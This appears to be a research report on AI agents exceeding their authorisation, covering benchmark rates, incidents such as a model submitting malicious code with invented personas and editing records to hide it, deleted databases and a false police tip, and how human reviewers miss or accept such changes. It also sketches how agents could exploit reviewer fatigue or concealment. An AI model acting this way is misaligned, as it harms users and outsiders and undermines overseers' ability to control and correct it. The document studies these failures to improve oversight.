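Their method could make a better test, since it isn't specific to reward-seeking. Researchers could train one copy of a model on documents in which overseers routinely undo unauthorised changes, and another on documents in which overseers let them stand. If the second copy made unauthorised changes much more often, that would suggest that its behaviour depends on whether it expects overseers to let them stand. Both sets of documents would have to make clear that overseers object equally to the changes. Otherwise the second copy might act because it mistakenly inferred that overseers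 who let changes stand don't mind them.

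## What AI agents have done in tests and in use

To present its overseer with a fait accompli, an agent must act without permission. Researchers have measured how often agents do that across thousands of test runs, but they know much less about what the agents expect to happen afterwards.

### How often agents overreach

*Act on Your Behalf, Beyond Your Authorization* (Zhang, Li and colleagues, 2026) describes AuthorizationBench, a test with 286 tasks based on 44 documented cases of agents going beyond what their users had asked for. The tasks use invented accounts and files, and each has an instruction, a description of success and a list of actions that the instruction doesn't authorise. In one task, the user wants help with a programming error and lets the agent consult a forum. During one run, the agent found the right fix but also posted a reply containing sensitive code from the user's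 account.

An agent can complete every task without overreaching, but the software doesn't block unauthorised actions. The tasks put ordinary pressure on the agent, such as a vague instruction, an out-of-date note in its memory, or a permitted route that takes more steps than the forbidden one. Zhang and colleagues ran every task once with each combination of four models, two levels of reasoning effort and three harnesses (the software that connects a model to its tools), for a total of 6,864 runs. A Claude model judged the results, and a person who checked 100 of them agreed with 97 of its verdicts on overreach.

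Agents overreached in 19.2% of the runs. The rate ranged from 10.5% for GPT-5.6 Sol to 26.6% for GLM 5.3, both at high effort in OpenAI's harness. Overall, the rate was almost the same at low reasoning effort (19.3%) and high reasoning effort (19.1%).

Agents overreached about as often in runs where they completed the task (19.1%) as in runs where they didn't. A user therefore can't treat a completed task as a sign that the agent stayed within its authorisation. The figures also give no evidence that agents overreach mainly when it helps them finish, as they might if they were weighing the gain against the risk that their action would be reversed.

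In 87 matched pairs of tasks, agents overreached more often under ordinary pressure (23.5%) than when an outsider had planted malicious instructions or a forged permission (17.6%). Training may have made models better at resisting attackers than at recognizing the limits of their own task.

Qu, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Overeager Coding Agents*, ran a similar test on programming work, with 500 scenarios and about 7,500 runs. In one scenario, a user casually asks the agent to tidy a folder containing two junk files, some project files and an old settings file with the only copy of a live system's passwords. Three of the four coding agents they compared deleted the passwords.

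Agents overreached more often when the user had not spelled out the limits. Qu and colleagues wrote 76 scenarios in two versions, one of which stated what the agent could touch. The coding agent Claude Code, running the model GLM-4.6, never overreached with that statement and did so 17.1% of the time without it. For two other models, omitting the statement raised the rate by 12 and 17 percentage points. The usual effect is probably smaller, because Qu and colleagues picked these scenarios by hand, and the difference for GLM-4.6 was only 2.6 points in their larger set, where they varied several other features at random.

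An agent that oversteps only where nobody has stated a limit may have misjudged its authority, or it may be deliberately looking for gaps, as Altman's challengers do with red lines.

The harness mattered even more than the model in this test:

| Harness | Sonnet 4.6 | MiniMax M2.7 | GLM-4.6 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Code | 27.7% | 11.8% | 12.8% |
| Codex CLI | 5.4% | 6.6% | 13.5% |
| Gemini CLI | 10.4% | 10.0% | 13.1% |
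| OpenHands | 1.1% | 0.2% | 4.5% |

OpenHands stops and asks whether to continue, while the other three harnesses ran with their permission checks switched off. OpenHands completed about 75% of its tasks, slightly more than the others, though this figure excludes its runs that hit the time limit. The advantage didn't carry over to AuthorizationBench, where the average rates for OpenHands and two other harnesses differed by less than two points. How developers configure a harness may therefore matter more than which one they choose.

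### Do better models overreach more?

*Authorization Drift in LLM Agents* (Cao, Zeng and colleagues, 2026) tested 13 models on 648 tasks, each with a permitted route and a tempting unauthorised shortcut. Models that completed at least 90% of the tasks overreached in 43% to 61% of their runs. Three Llama models, which completed between 27% and 63% of the tasks, overreached in fewer than 18% of their runs.

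This pattern arises partly because an agent that gets stuck early has little chance to overreach. The two results don't contradict each other, since AuthorizationBench compared only four models, three of which completed about 95% of the tasks, and could easily have missed the pattern.

The rates are so high partly because Cao and colleagues kept only tasks that produced overreach in at least two of eight runs with two trial models. They describe the result as a stress test, not an estimate of what happens in ordinary use. People who checked 20 of the tasks judged the permitted route feasible in only 70% of them. However, at least one model completed 86% of the analysed tasks without overreaching.

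The most common overreach in this test was collecting too much data. For example, an agent asked to draft a follow-up email also searched private customer records and a manager's mailbox. Claude Sonnet 4.6 exceeded limits on data in 54% of tasks, but exceeded limits on how long it should continue in only 20%. Reading a mailbox can do harm, but it doesn't change anything the overseer would need to undo. The parcel company's access key, which still existed after its job was done, is an example of the rarer problem of continuing too long.

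### Rates outside the benchmarks

A benchmark puts a temptation in every task, so its rates are weak evidence of how often agents overreach in ordinary use. This is especially true of *SNARE* (2026), which adapts its scenarios to draw out overreach and found it in 19.5% of 10,000 runs. That rate is close to AuthorizationBench's 19.2% only by coincidence.

According to the summary in *Reckless Agentic Behavior*, Anthropic monitored real use of Claude Mythos Preview, an early version of its most capable line of models, and found that the model got around a restriction in fewer than 0.01% of completions. A completion is a single response, and one job can take hundreds. If the rate were exactly 0.01%, a job with 100 responses would have about a 1% chance of including such an act. The true rate could be higher, because monitoring counts only the cases it detects.

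The same summary compares Mythos Preview with an older model, Claude Opus 4.6, in a test of destructive behaviour in Claude Code. In runs that started from text written in advance, Mythos Preview had a destructive rate of 18–25%, compared with 40–48% for Opus 4.6. It is hard to know how much of this large improvement would remain if the model thought nobody was testing it. Lim and Neo (2026) point out in *Probing agent overeagerness in realistic settings with continuation audits* that capable models increasingly recognise artificial tests and adjust their behaviour.

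### Asking and then acting anyway

In AuthorizationBench, agents could contact a simulated user at any point. In 32% of runs they did so before finishing, and they overreached in 14.0% of those runs, compared with 21.6% of the others. Asking may not have caused the difference, since a cautious agent would probably both ask more and overreach less.

Agents sometimes fail to ask even when they can recognise that they should. *DelegationBench* (2026) compared models' judgments about when an agent should ask with what those models did when acting. The models asked less often than their own judgments suggested they should, so not knowing the limit can't explain all overreach.

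*Ambient Persuasion in a Deployed AI Agent* (2026) describes an agent that signalled it was seeking permission for a step, then took the step without waiting for the answer. Whenever an operation failed, the agent tried again with greater privileges, treating each obstacle as a technical fault rather than a limit on its authority. The paper also considers a more mundane explanation, that the model was bad at keeping track of which instructions took priority.

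A clearer rule stops some models but not others. Lim and Neo took 100 real coding sessions, cut each one off partway through, and had another model play the user from there. They tested three models in three situations, producing 900 continuations. About 70% received the lowest possible score for overeagerness.

In one situation, the agent needed to edit a file that the system had locked, and all three models sometimes got around the lock. After Lim and Neo added an explicit ban to the project's instructions, GPT-5.6 Terra and DeepSeek V4 Pro completely stopped getting around it, which suggests that they had treated the absence of a ban as permission. Kimi K3 kept doing it despite the ban, so its overreach is harder to explain as a misunderstanding about authority, though it may still have been aiming only to finish the edit.

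### METR's catalogue of incidents

METR (Model Evaluation and Threat Research) is a non-profit that tests advanced AI models. Its *Documented AI Agent Incidents* lists 44 cases in which agents took steps that were clearly against the user's intention. Of these, 18 came from METR's own tests of models' abilities, 21 from Anthropic's public reports on its models, 3 from an OpenAI blog post and 2 from companies that shared them anonymously. METR left out tests designed to provoke misbehaviour.

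It scores each case on two scales. Overreach measures how far beyond its intended scope the agent knowingly went, and deception measures what it did to avoid detection or conceal its actions. METR's *June 2026 progress report* (2026) lists acquiring resources the agent wasn't meant to have as an example of overreach, and discouraging an investigation as an example of deception. Each scale has four levels, based on how much oversight it would have taken to catch or stop the agent. At the lowest level the agent stays within the task's bounds, and at the highest it resists people who are actively investigating it or trying to shut it down.

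Twenty-five of the 44 cases involved both overreach and deception. In five, the agent took steps that could have fooled the user even on closer review. None of the agents effectively disabled a monitor or erased evidence from its logs, so METR concludes that routine monitoring could have caught every case if somebody had applied it.

These numbers can't be turned into rates. METR chose the 18 cases from its own tests because they were the most interesting of more than 100 instances of cheating, and the public cases depend on what companies noticed and decided to publish. The finding about logs has a similar weakness, because an agent that erased its traces would be less likely to be catalogued. There is some reason to think agents could try this, since Anthropic's published case studies of agents acting against instructions include altering records and hiding a code change.

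Whether the 25 deceptive cases resemble faits accomplis depends mainly on whether the agent needed the deception to last forever, as an embezzler does, or only until people relied on the change. METR's scales don't distinguish between the two or record whether the user left the change in place.

### The attack on a software project

In July 2026 the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) was testing how well AI agents could break into a simulated computer network. According to AISI's *Incident Report*, the institute ran the test 122 times, using seven models. It had deliberately given them internet access and switched off the developers' filters against misuse. In 10 runs, agents took 19 unsanctioned actions against real people and organisations. Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 took 17 of them and OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol took two. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident*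 (2026) reports that the Mythos 5 actions occurred in 9 of that model's 43 runs.

In the most serious case, Mythos 5 submitted malicious code to a public software project that had nothing to do with the test. It invented several people and used them to press the project's maintainer to approve the code. When someone publicly challenged the submission, the agent edited its earlier activity to make it look harmless. The maintainer rejected the code. AISI's security staff noticed unusual data leaving the system and stopped the runs within about an hour. They later worked with GitHub, the site hosting the project, to remove what the agent had left there.

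The agent had gone beyond the exercise's intended scope, the simulated network. AISI hadn't thought it necessary to tell the agent to stay off the open internet or to avoid deceiving people. In some runs, a faulty prompt also led the agent to believe it couldn't solve the task within scope. The prompt doesn't fully explain the behavior, since agents did the same in some runs where they had the information they needed.

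It is less clear whether Mythos 5 knew that its targets were real. In *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour*, Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues (2026) replayed the episode in simulated copies of the original test. The model often reasoned, on invalid grounds, that the people it was attacking were part of the simulation. It also frequently attacked in situations where it said, when asked directly, that attacking would harm real people. The researchers found similar results in models from other developers.

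Mythos 5 could therefore give the right answer about the limit without acting on it. In its October follow-up, AISI (2026) lists alignment failures, including a failure to respect limits, among the causes of the incident. Newer models behaved better than Mythos 5. XenoSpectrum's *Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 Used Fake Accounts to Push Malicious Code* (2026) reports that Anthropic and AISI disagree about whether this was due to better training or to the newer models' greater awareness of being evaluated.

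A smaller episode in the same test is more relevant to lasting gains. One agent left public messages offering to work with other agents on the same challenge, with instructions for reusing the accounts and files it had set up. Later agents found and used them, so even those that had started afresh benefited from its work.

Other models besides Mythos 5 have reached real systems during security tests. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) describes four cases in which Claude models gained unauthorised access to other organisations' systems. These models had a much better excuse than Mythos 5, because they had been told in their instructions that they were in a simulation without internet access. A configuration mistake had connected them to the internet anyway.

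Anthropic then searched about 481 million transcripts, with Claude reviewing the 9.2 million flagged by a first scan, and found no other case as serious. This suggests such incidents are very rare in Anthropic's own tests and training, although an earlier, narrower search had missed one of the four.

### Real websites and a false police tip

Less dramatic overreach can also affect outsiders. Anthropic's *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use* (October 2026) reported four kinds of action that Claude took on real websites. Claude exploited a basic software flaw to run commands on a server, submitted a sensitive form, reached data for which a site required a token or a fee, and got around limits on its own web-browsing tool. Some of the websites belonged to US federal, state or local government agencies.

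The limits were mostly restrictions that a website or Anthropic had built into its systems. In most cases Claude met a restriction and worked around it instead of stopping, so it had at least some sign that the limit existed. But it may not have understood the restriction as a prohibition, because software agents run into errors all the time, and working around an error is often what the user wants.

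Fortune reported in *After Anthropic's Claude AI submits a false tip* (October 2026) that Claude Haiku 4.5 had submitted a false tip in July through a form on a Philadelphia police site that collects information about unsolved murders. The tip was marked as spam, so it apparently changed nothing. Anthropic found and reported it about two months later, so whatever the agent said about its work had not alerted anyone sooner.

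Anthropic says all these cases had minimal real-world impact. Whether an action's effects can be undone depends on the action. Police can discard a false tip, but a website's owner can't take back data an agent has already read.

### Deleted databases and a deleted inbox

In 2026 a Cursor coding agent running on a Claude model was supposed to migrate data for a company called PocketOS, but it deleted the company's live database. Qu and colleagues cite Jer Crane's report that the deletion took nine seconds and that nobody had to confirm it. The agent also deleted the backup, which the company kept on the same storage volume.

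The speed of the deletion doesn't show what the agent knew, because software runs authorised and unauthorised commands equally fast. Disclosure mattered little here, since a company soon notices that its live database is gone. PocketOS couldn't reverse the deletion in the usual way because the nearest backup was gone too.

An agent can also mislead people about whether they can reverse a change. In July 2025 an agent from the software company Replit deleted more than 1,200 records belonging to the investor Jason Lemkin. Lemkin said the agent wrongly told him they could not be restored. In Maass's inequality, such a claim lowers the owner's estimate of *v*, the chance that reversal will work. If Lemkin had believed the agent and given up, a recoverable loss would have become permanent, whether the agent was lying or mistaken.

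In February 2026 Summer Yue, who worked on AI alignment at Meta, asked OpenClaw, an open-source personal assistant, to suggest which emails to archive or delete and to wait for approval before doing anything. OpenClaw began deleting emails without waiting. Yue told it to stop in messages sent from a phone, but it kept going, and Yue had to run to the computer to shut it down.

Yue thought the inbox was so large that the agent ran out of room in its working memory and condensed the earlier conversation, and that the instruction to wait was gone by the time it acted. The agent later admitted that it had broken the rule, but this shows only that it could recognise the violation once Yue pointed it out.

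### Language models playing states

In *AI Arms and Influence* (2026), GPT-5.2, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 3 Flash played opposing leaders in simulated nuclear crises, the kind of situation the theory was originally about. Threats provoked counter-escalation more often than compliance. Even under acute pressure, no model chose accommodation or withdrawal, and at most they reduced the level of violence. All-out nuclear attacks were rare but did occur.

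The study's main findings are about threats and escalation and don't include a count of faits accomplis, but they bear on the strategy indirectly. If threats rarely bring compliance, a player who wants territory has more reason to take it without asking, which fits the historical record. The refusal to withdraw is harder to interpret. A defender can leave a seized island in the attacker's hands without withdrawing or announcing a concession, so a model that never backs down might still accept a small loss.

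The researchers asked the models to play rival leaders, and the models' play supported some of Schelling's ideas about commitment. These results support only the claim that models have absorbed a good deal of human strategic thinking. Even many faits accomplis in such a simulation would be little evidence of how a model treats its overseers, because the models were playing assigned roles.

### Do any of these cases count?

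Most of the incidents meet some of the conditions for a fait accompli:

| Case | What fits | What is missing or doubtful |
|---|---|---|
| Malicious code for a software project | Nobody had authorised the attempt | The plan needed the maintainer's approval, which the agent tried to win by deceit |
| Accounts left for later agents | A small gain that lasted beyond one run | No sign that the agent expected AISI to find out and tolerate it |
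| Data behind a fee or token | Unilateral and limited, and the owner lost control of access | The owner apparently had no chance to accept or refuse |
| False police tip | Unilateral and limited | The agent had nothing to keep if the police let it stand |
| PocketOS database | Unilateral, with a heavy loss | The agent gained nothing, and the loss was hardly limited |
| OpenClaw inbox | Unilateral, and against an express instruction | The agent had probably lost track of the instruction |

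None of these cases establishes that the agent expected its overseers to accept what it had done. The case in *Ambient Persuasion in a Deployed AI Agent* comes closer than most, because the agent raised the question of permission and then made the answer irrelevant by acting before it came, much like a branch manager who signs a lease and apologises later. But a person who acts while a request is pending usually has some idea of how the boss will react, and nothing in the agent's behaviour shows that it did.

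The benchmark results have the same gap. They show that agents often act first, which is equally consistent with a habit learned from graders who never undo anything and with misreading vague instructions one time in five. Of the four explanations for the parcel company's key, there is strong evidence for error and for overreach in pursuit of a task, suggestive evidence for a learned habit, and almost none for a planned series of gains.

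### An experiment on acceptance

No published test appears to have had an overseer accept or reverse one overstep and then tracked what the agent did next. Such a test would give the most direct evidence. In the closest studies, Lim and Neo varied whether the rules contained a ban, but not what happened to an agent that broke it, and Cao and colleagues varied the model and the harness.

AuthorizationBench holds the overseer's reaction constant. Its simulated user refuses any unauthorised action that the agent proposes. If the agent reports that it has already taken one, the user tells it to stop and finish the task. The user never tells the agent to undo anything, so every unauthorised change that the agent reports stays in place. Zhang and colleagues therefore can't tell whether agents would have behaved differently with a user who reversed such changes. They also limited each run to about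 five minutes and 35 turns, and note that this may miss failures that develop over days or repeated sessions.

*When AI Agents Act on Our Behalf* counts 56 incidents from real use in which an agent's behaviour drifted over repeated interaction. Of these, 43 involved systems with relatively little autonomy, which had usually carried something over from earlier exchanges. The drift category covers every kind of accumulated input, so it doesn't isolate the cases where a user tolerated one overstep and the agent then took a larger one.

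A suitable experiment would give an agent with a memory a series of jobs for the same overseer. The record of the first job would show the agent overstepping, for instance by issuing itself a key. Researchers should put the same overstep into every agent's record. If they waited for agents to overstep by themselves, they would be comparing the bolder runs with the more cautious ones. They would then assign each agent at random to one of four reactions:

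| Reaction | What the overseer tells the agent | What happens to the change |
|---|---|---|
| Reversal | "I would have refused this", and undoing it was easy | The overseer removes it |
| Reluctant acceptance | "I would have refused this", but undoing it would stop other work | It stays |
| Silence | Nothing | It stays |
| Approval | The agent may do this from now on | It stays |

The comparison between reversal and reluctant acceptance matters most. The overseer objects in the same words both times, and the only difference is how hard the change is to undo. If agents overstep more after reluctant acceptance than after reversal, the reason can't simply be that they think the overseer doesn't mind. Silence is more realistic but harder to interpret, because an agent could reasonably take it for consent. Approval shows how strongly the agent responds to real permission, and anything it does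 within that permission isn't overreach.

The next job should use a different system, so that the agent can't just repeat or avoid the same act. It should offer an approved route and two unauthorised shortcuts that are no faster, one easy to undo and the other difficult. An agent that has learned to respect the limit would ask permission more often after a reversal. An agent pursuing lasting gains might switch to the shortcut that is difficult to undo. That switch would be much stronger evidence of planning than a change in the overall rate.

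To test for salami tactics, researchers could extend the series to ten jobs and measure whether the oversteps grow after each acceptance. They would also need a comparison group of agents that do the same jobs with no memory of the overseer's reactions. Any growth in both groups must have a cause other than those reactions, such as the later jobs being more tempting.

The experiment would not have to be especially large. If agents normally overstep in 19% of runs, detecting a rise to 25% would take roughly 750 runs for each reaction, assuming independent runs and the usual 80% chance of detecting a real effect. Zhang and colleagues ran more than twice that total. Runs on the same task tend to resemble each other, so the number needed would be higher.

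Realism would be harder to achieve. A model that suspects it is being tested may behave well whatever the overseer does. Lim and Neo's method of continuing real sessions could help, since only 5 of their 900 continuations contained even an uncertain remark about being in a test. Using real sessions would also make the planted overstep look more like part of the agent's own history.

If agents overstepped as often after an overseer reversed an earlier overstep as after the overseer accepted one, that would count against the idea that agents learn an overseer's tolerance while they work. The agents might still have learned a fixed habit of acting first in training, since that habit would produce the same result.

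## Whether people notice and reverse what agents have done

An unauthorised change can survive human oversight if people never notice it, notice it too late to undo it, or notice it in time but leave it in place.

Only the last of these is the acceptance that a fait accompli relies on. Researchers have plenty of data on how people respond to agents' requests but much less on how they respond to finished changes, so most evidence on acceptance is indirect.

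### Changes that nobody notices

People mostly check what an agent produces, where an unauthorised act may leave no trace. *From Delegation to Action Approval* (Wu, Wermke and colleagues, 2026) surveyed 203 developers who use coding agents. About half said they carefully reviewed most or all of the code their agents wrote, but only 20% logged or audited what the agents did. An engineer at the parcel company could have read every line of the address fix and found nothing wrong, because the access key wasn't part of the code.

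Users' experience is a poor guide to how often agents fail in ways that are hard to notice. In *Babysitting AI Agents* (2026), people rated 23 kinds of agent failure, with 14 to 17 people rating each. They had most often encountered social failures, such as an agent agreeing too readily, which are visible in the reply. Some failures they considered severe were hard to notice. People tended to report more experience of the noticeable kinds, so they probably underestimate how often agents get around security controls.

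A hidden fault can also spread. *When AI Agents Act on Our Behalf* describes an agent from the software company Lovable that wrote an access check that let in the people it should have blocked. More than 170 apps shipped with the fault before anyone noticed it.

Huang (2026) points out in *When AI Agents Fail, People Ask the Wrong Question About Why* that a user may approve dozens of individually reasonable operations without ever being asked about their combined outcome.

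### Changes that people notice too late

Overseers generally risk noticing problems late because they can't watch agents continuously. In *Anticipatory Human Oversight of Agentic AI*, Baum, Kiener and colleagues (2026) argue that reviewing each action would defeat the purpose of using an agent, and that a harmful pattern across many actions may become visible only afterwards.

A simple calculation shows how long a change can go undetected. Suppose someone inspects a system every *T* days and each inspection has a probability *p* of catching an unauthorised change. The average delay before detection is:

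*T*(1/*p* − 1/2)

With monthly inspections that never miss anything, the average delay before a change is found is about 15 days. If each inspection catches half of such changes, the average rises to 45 days, and if each catches one in five, to 135 days. The six weeks that the parcel company took to find the key would therefore be about average for monthly inspections that catch half of such changes. The formula assumes that missing a change once doesn't make a reviewer more likely to miss it again. In practice, a reviewer who has skipped a line in the log once will probably skip it again, which would make the delay longer.

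Some changes are irreversible as soon as they are made. *When AI Agents Act on Our Behalf* describes a case in which Google's Antigravity agent was supposed to clear one project's temporary files but deleted an entire drive partition. Its command bypassed the recycle bin, and attempts to recover the files mostly failed.

Irreversible actions seem to be rare. For Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026), Claude classified 998,481 tool calls (single uses of a tool by an agent) and judged 0.8% of them, or about 8,000, to be irreversible. Somebody could in principle undo the rest. The figure reflects whether each action was reversible when the agent took it, so issuing an access key would count as reversible even though deleting the key became disruptive within weeks.

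### What people approve

Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) reports that users approve 97% of the coding agent's permission requests. This doesn't prove that they are careless, since careful users would also approve nearly all requests if nearly all were harmless.

Anthropic hired 1,053 testers and inserted a clearly dangerous command into one approval request partway through each session. The testers refused only 13.6% of these commands. They refused about 17% early in a session and about 5% after 50 or more requests, although testers who had already clicked through that many may have been hastier from the start. The testers had no work of their own at risk. Anthropic published the results to justify replacing most approval requests with an automated check, which blocked 89% of the same commands.

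People resisted more in *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?*, the experiment with a scripted day of 18 actions. One group had to approve every action, while another set rules in advance and mostly chose to be asked.

| What people had to judge | Who judged it | Share refused |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary permission requests | Claude Code users | 3% |
| Plans for a piece of work | Claude Code users | 39% |
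| One dangerous command in a session | 1,053 paid testers | 14% |
| Overreach, with every action needing approval | 34 people outside the software industry | 60% |
| Overreach, where a person's own rule was "ask" | 35 people outside the software industry | 33% |

Part of the difference probably comes from how well people understood the request. The scripted day described each action in plain language. In the group that reviewed every action, 88% let the agent call the airport to confirm a flight, but only 21% let it announce publicly that they were travelling. A plan is also easier to judge than a line of code. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026) examined 290 reports about agents and users' files and found that weak user review contributed to 105. In 80 of these, the user had switched on automatic approval, and in 31 the request didn't reveal what would happen, as when an agent asks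 to run a routine-looking setup script that could contain anything.

Objections can also weaken when a concrete case comes up. Participants in the group with rules had to decide 56 times whether to approve an action that they had said before the session the agent should never take. They approved it 24 times. They still felt as much in control as the other groups did.

These are all decisions about requests, so they are only indirect evidence about faits accomplis. Someone who would have approved a request will presumably leave the finished action alone, and an agent gains little by not asking them. The people who would have refused matter more, but no published study seems to have measured how many of them would undo the action if they found it already done. Researchers could test this by showing some participants an unauthorised step as a request and others the same step as a finished change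 with an undo button.

### How habits change with experience

Automatic approval becomes more common with experience. In Anthropic's February study, people with fewer than 50 Claude Code sessions let the agent run without any approval in about 20% of sessions. By 750 sessions, the share was over 40%. Of the 107 software practitioners questioned for *Let the Agent Do It?*, 34% said they had become less careful with permission requests over time. About 48% said they read requests carefully, and 21% said they approved them by default.

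Hearing about accidents doesn't seem to make people more careful. In Wu and colleagues' survey of developers, 70% of those who knew of a security or privacy problem involving agents often approved at least one type of action without close review, compared with 43% of those who knew of none. The difference remained after the researchers adjusted for how often and how long people had used agents, which matters because heavy users may both hear about more problems and approve more actions.

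Experiencing a failure may even reassure people. Participants in *Babysitting AI Agents* who had experienced a type of failure considered it less serious and were less deterred from delegating by it. Perhaps they had learned that most failures are survivable, which is roughly what a state hopes its neighbour will conclude after it seizes a small piece of territory. But Wu and colleagues surveyed only current users, so their sample would have missed anyone who gave up on agents after a bad incident.

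### Does overseeing agents make people worse at it?

Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi (2026), in *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop*, argue that users take shortcuts when supervising agents, because they also have their own work to do and an agent produces plans, actions and explanations faster than anyone can read them. For example, users assume that the agent will do exactly what its plan describes, or that code must be correct if it passes its tests.

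As an agent becomes more capable and does more of the work, its user gets less practice at it. The user is then less able to recognise a mistake or take over on the rare occasions when this matters most. The psychologist Lisanne Bainbridge described this problem in 1983 as an "irony of automation".

Mitchell and colleagues also describe a possible feedback loop. If developers treat users' approvals as a sign of success, and tired users approve whatever reads smoothly, training will favour confident summaries that are easy to skim. Those summaries make the next user less likely to look closely.

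The position paper draws on other people's studies, and some steps in its argument have better support than others. The decline in attention fits the results from Anthropic's testers. The evidence on lost skill comes largely from other kinds of automation and from people using AI for tasks such as writing essays. Overseeing agents is a different job, though it is reasonable to expect a similar loss in an engineer who has done it for two years. The feedback loop is a hypothesis.

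One objection is that people will adapt to agents as they did to search engines. Mitchell and colleagues reply that a search engine returns results for users to judge, whereas users must authorise an agent's actions while a longer plan is already under way.

Better design may help more than this argument suggests. The 12 participants in *Overseeing Agents Without Constant Oversight* (2026) found errors in agents' work faster with a redesigned display. In *Dark Patterns Meet GUI Agents* (2025), people supervising an agent in a browser often accepted its actions passively but almost always examined an action when the agent stopped to ask about it, for example before placing an order. Perhaps people pay attention to requests as long as there aren't too many of them. Mitchell and colleagues agree that better tools are necessary but don't expect them to eliminate fatigue from long sessions. For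 that, they recommend measures such as breaks and rotating staff.

### Why finished work is harder to refuse

Rejecting a change an agent has already made takes more work than rejecting a proposal, because the overseer has to find out what the agent did, undo it, and often get the work done some other way.

People also tend to keep what they already have, even when someone else picked it for them. In a 1989 experiment, the economist Jack Knetsch gave some participants a coffee mug and others a large bar of chocolate, then offered each group the chance to swap. Another group could choose either item, and 56% took the mug, so tastes were fairly evenly divided. But 89% of those given the mug kept it, and 90% of those given the chocolate kept that.

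Late detection can turn this preference from a reason to reverse the agent's action into a reason to keep it. The day after the parcel company's agent issued its key, an administrator would still have thought of the old arrangement as normal. Six weeks later, removing the key would have felt to the staff like taking something away.

Sunk costs also influence whether people reverse what an agent has done. The staff had spent hours building their refund checks around the key. Those hours shouldn't affect the decision, because nobody could get them back either way, but people are often reluctant to abandon something they have worked on. An administrator who hesitates because refunds would stop that afternoon isn't being irrational, though, since keeping the key would prevent that.

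Half of the developers surveyed by Wu and colleagues agreed that they sometimes approved code they didn't fully understand because rewriting it would take too long. Developers who found it demanding to monitor agents while doing other tasks were somewhat more likely to agree. In the same survey, 69% thought line-by-line review could not keep up with the code agents produce.

Suppose one piece of work in ten has a serious problem, and a careful review always finds it. Reviewing finished work takes an hour, and redoing bad work takes three. Reviewing everything and redoing the bad work would take an average of 1.3 hours per piece, so it is worthwhile only if a missed problem would waste more than 13 hours. If the reviewer could instead spend five minutes reading a proposal and ask for a different one without losing any time, checking would be worthwhile for any problem that would waste more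 than 50 minutes. A sensible reviewer would therefore let through finished work with problems that they would have stopped at the proposal stage.

One advantage of finished work is that reviewers can try it out. They can run a program to see whether it works, whereas a plan may be vague. Trying the work out helps them judge whether it is good but, as with the parcel company's key, which worked perfectly, it doesn't show whether the agent had permission to do it.

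### When people do step in

Experienced users auto-approve more often, but they also interrupt more often. In the February study, Anthropic found that people with about 10 Claude Code sessions interrupted the agent in 5% of turns, compared with around 9% for more experienced users. (A turn is a stretch of work between the agent starting and stopping.) Anthropic interprets this as a shift from approving each step to watching and intervening when something goes wrong. Surveys support that interpretation. Wu and colleagues found that 57% of developers watched their agents' output and intervened when needed, and 69% of the practitioners in *Let the Agent Do It?* said they interrupted, redirected or stopped agents.

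This is evidence against the idea that people stop paying attention, though it may overstate how vigilant they are. Someone who has switched off approval requests can object only by interrupting. If experienced users also give their agents longer jobs, each turn contains more to object to. Many interruptions also have nothing to do with an agent exceeding its authority. The most common reason, at 32%, was to supply missing technical context or a correction, and in another 17% the agent was slow, stuck or doing too much. However, about half of the developers surveyed by Wu and colleagues said they had intervened because an agent changed more than they had asked for, although interrupting an agent doesn't undo what it has already done.

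Code reviewers reject agents' work too. Wu and colleagues cite a study of 600 rejected pull requests, which are proposed changes to shared code that take effect only if a maintainer accepts them. Some were rejected because the agent misunderstood what the project needed or added features nobody wanted. The study began with rejected requests, so it can't show how often reviewers reject them. But *Let the Agent Do It?* reports that Gao and colleagues found maintainers accepted changes co-written by AI faster, and with fewer comments, than changes written by people alone. The AI-assisted changes may have been simpler. In any case, a reviewer can refuse a pull request by doing nothing.

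Companies have sometimes withdrawn or restricted a whole system. The design company Figma disabled a tool that kept producing copies of Apple's weather app, and Microsoft limited the length of conversations with its Bing chatbot after it declared its love for a journalist. *When AI Agents Act on Our Behalf* gives both examples and notes that users had no narrower way to control the behaviour. The companies were willing to give up something useful, but they acted after public embarrassment, and neither system had gained anything that the company had to take back. Britain fought for the Falklands but kept quiet about Southern Thule, and a company may similarly overlook an access key an agent has gained if the press doesn't report it.

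### Benefiting from inattention and relying on it

An agent benefits from inattention whenever its unauthorised change lasts because nobody looked, even if the change was an honest mistake. It relies on inattention if it would have acted differently had it expected somebody to look. Mitchell and colleagues warn that an agent that can predict what its overseer won't inspect could choose its plans, explanations or timing accordingly.

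The timing of an agent's requests might show whether it is exploiting reviewers' fatigue or benefiting from it by accident. Anthropic's testers missed dangerous commands more often late in a session, so any agent that happens to make a risky request late is more likely to get it approved. An agent that relied on this would hold back its risky requests or make many trivial ones first. Researchers could compare runs on the same tasks in which the agent believes either that a person is answering its requests or that an automated check with constant accuracy is. If it makes risky requests later only when it believes a person is answering, it is probably exploiting fatigue.

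An agent that hopes nobody will look is relying on concealment, as an embezzler does, whereas a fait accompli relies on the overseer seeing the change and letting it stand. Researchers could separate the two strategies by training copies of a model to expect different rates of reversal and telling every copy that the overseer sees each change immediately. A copy that depended on concealment would then hold back regardless of the reversal rate it expected, while one that counted on acceptance would go ahead only if it expected its changes to stand.

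## Oversight before an agent acts

People are often reluctant to undo what an agent has done, so it helps if the overseer decides before the agent acts. At the parcel company, refusing the agent a key to the customer database would have delayed one address check, while deleting the key six weeks later would stop refunds and delivery notices. The security team could also have vetoed the key at the start, whereas removing it later required overcoming the product team's veto.

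A company can withhold an agent's power to act, require approval before it acts, make it give notice and wait, or block suspicious actions automatically. Each method misses things that another might catch.

### Permissions outside the model

A model may ignore an instruction such as "do not delete files". *AI Agents Under EU Law* argues that such an instruction isn't a security control, and that the limit has to be enforced by software the model can't bypass. An agent that summarises emails needs to read an inbox but not to send or delete anything, so the email system should give it only the reading function.

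The parcel company's agent used a billing login that could still issue keys because of an old project. The company could have given the agent its own login with access only to the invoice code. The agent would still have corrected the address field, but it could not have issued itself a key, so it would have had to ask for one or report that it had not checked the customer database. If agents often needed this check, the company could build a tool that confirms whether an address matches without showing the customer's record.

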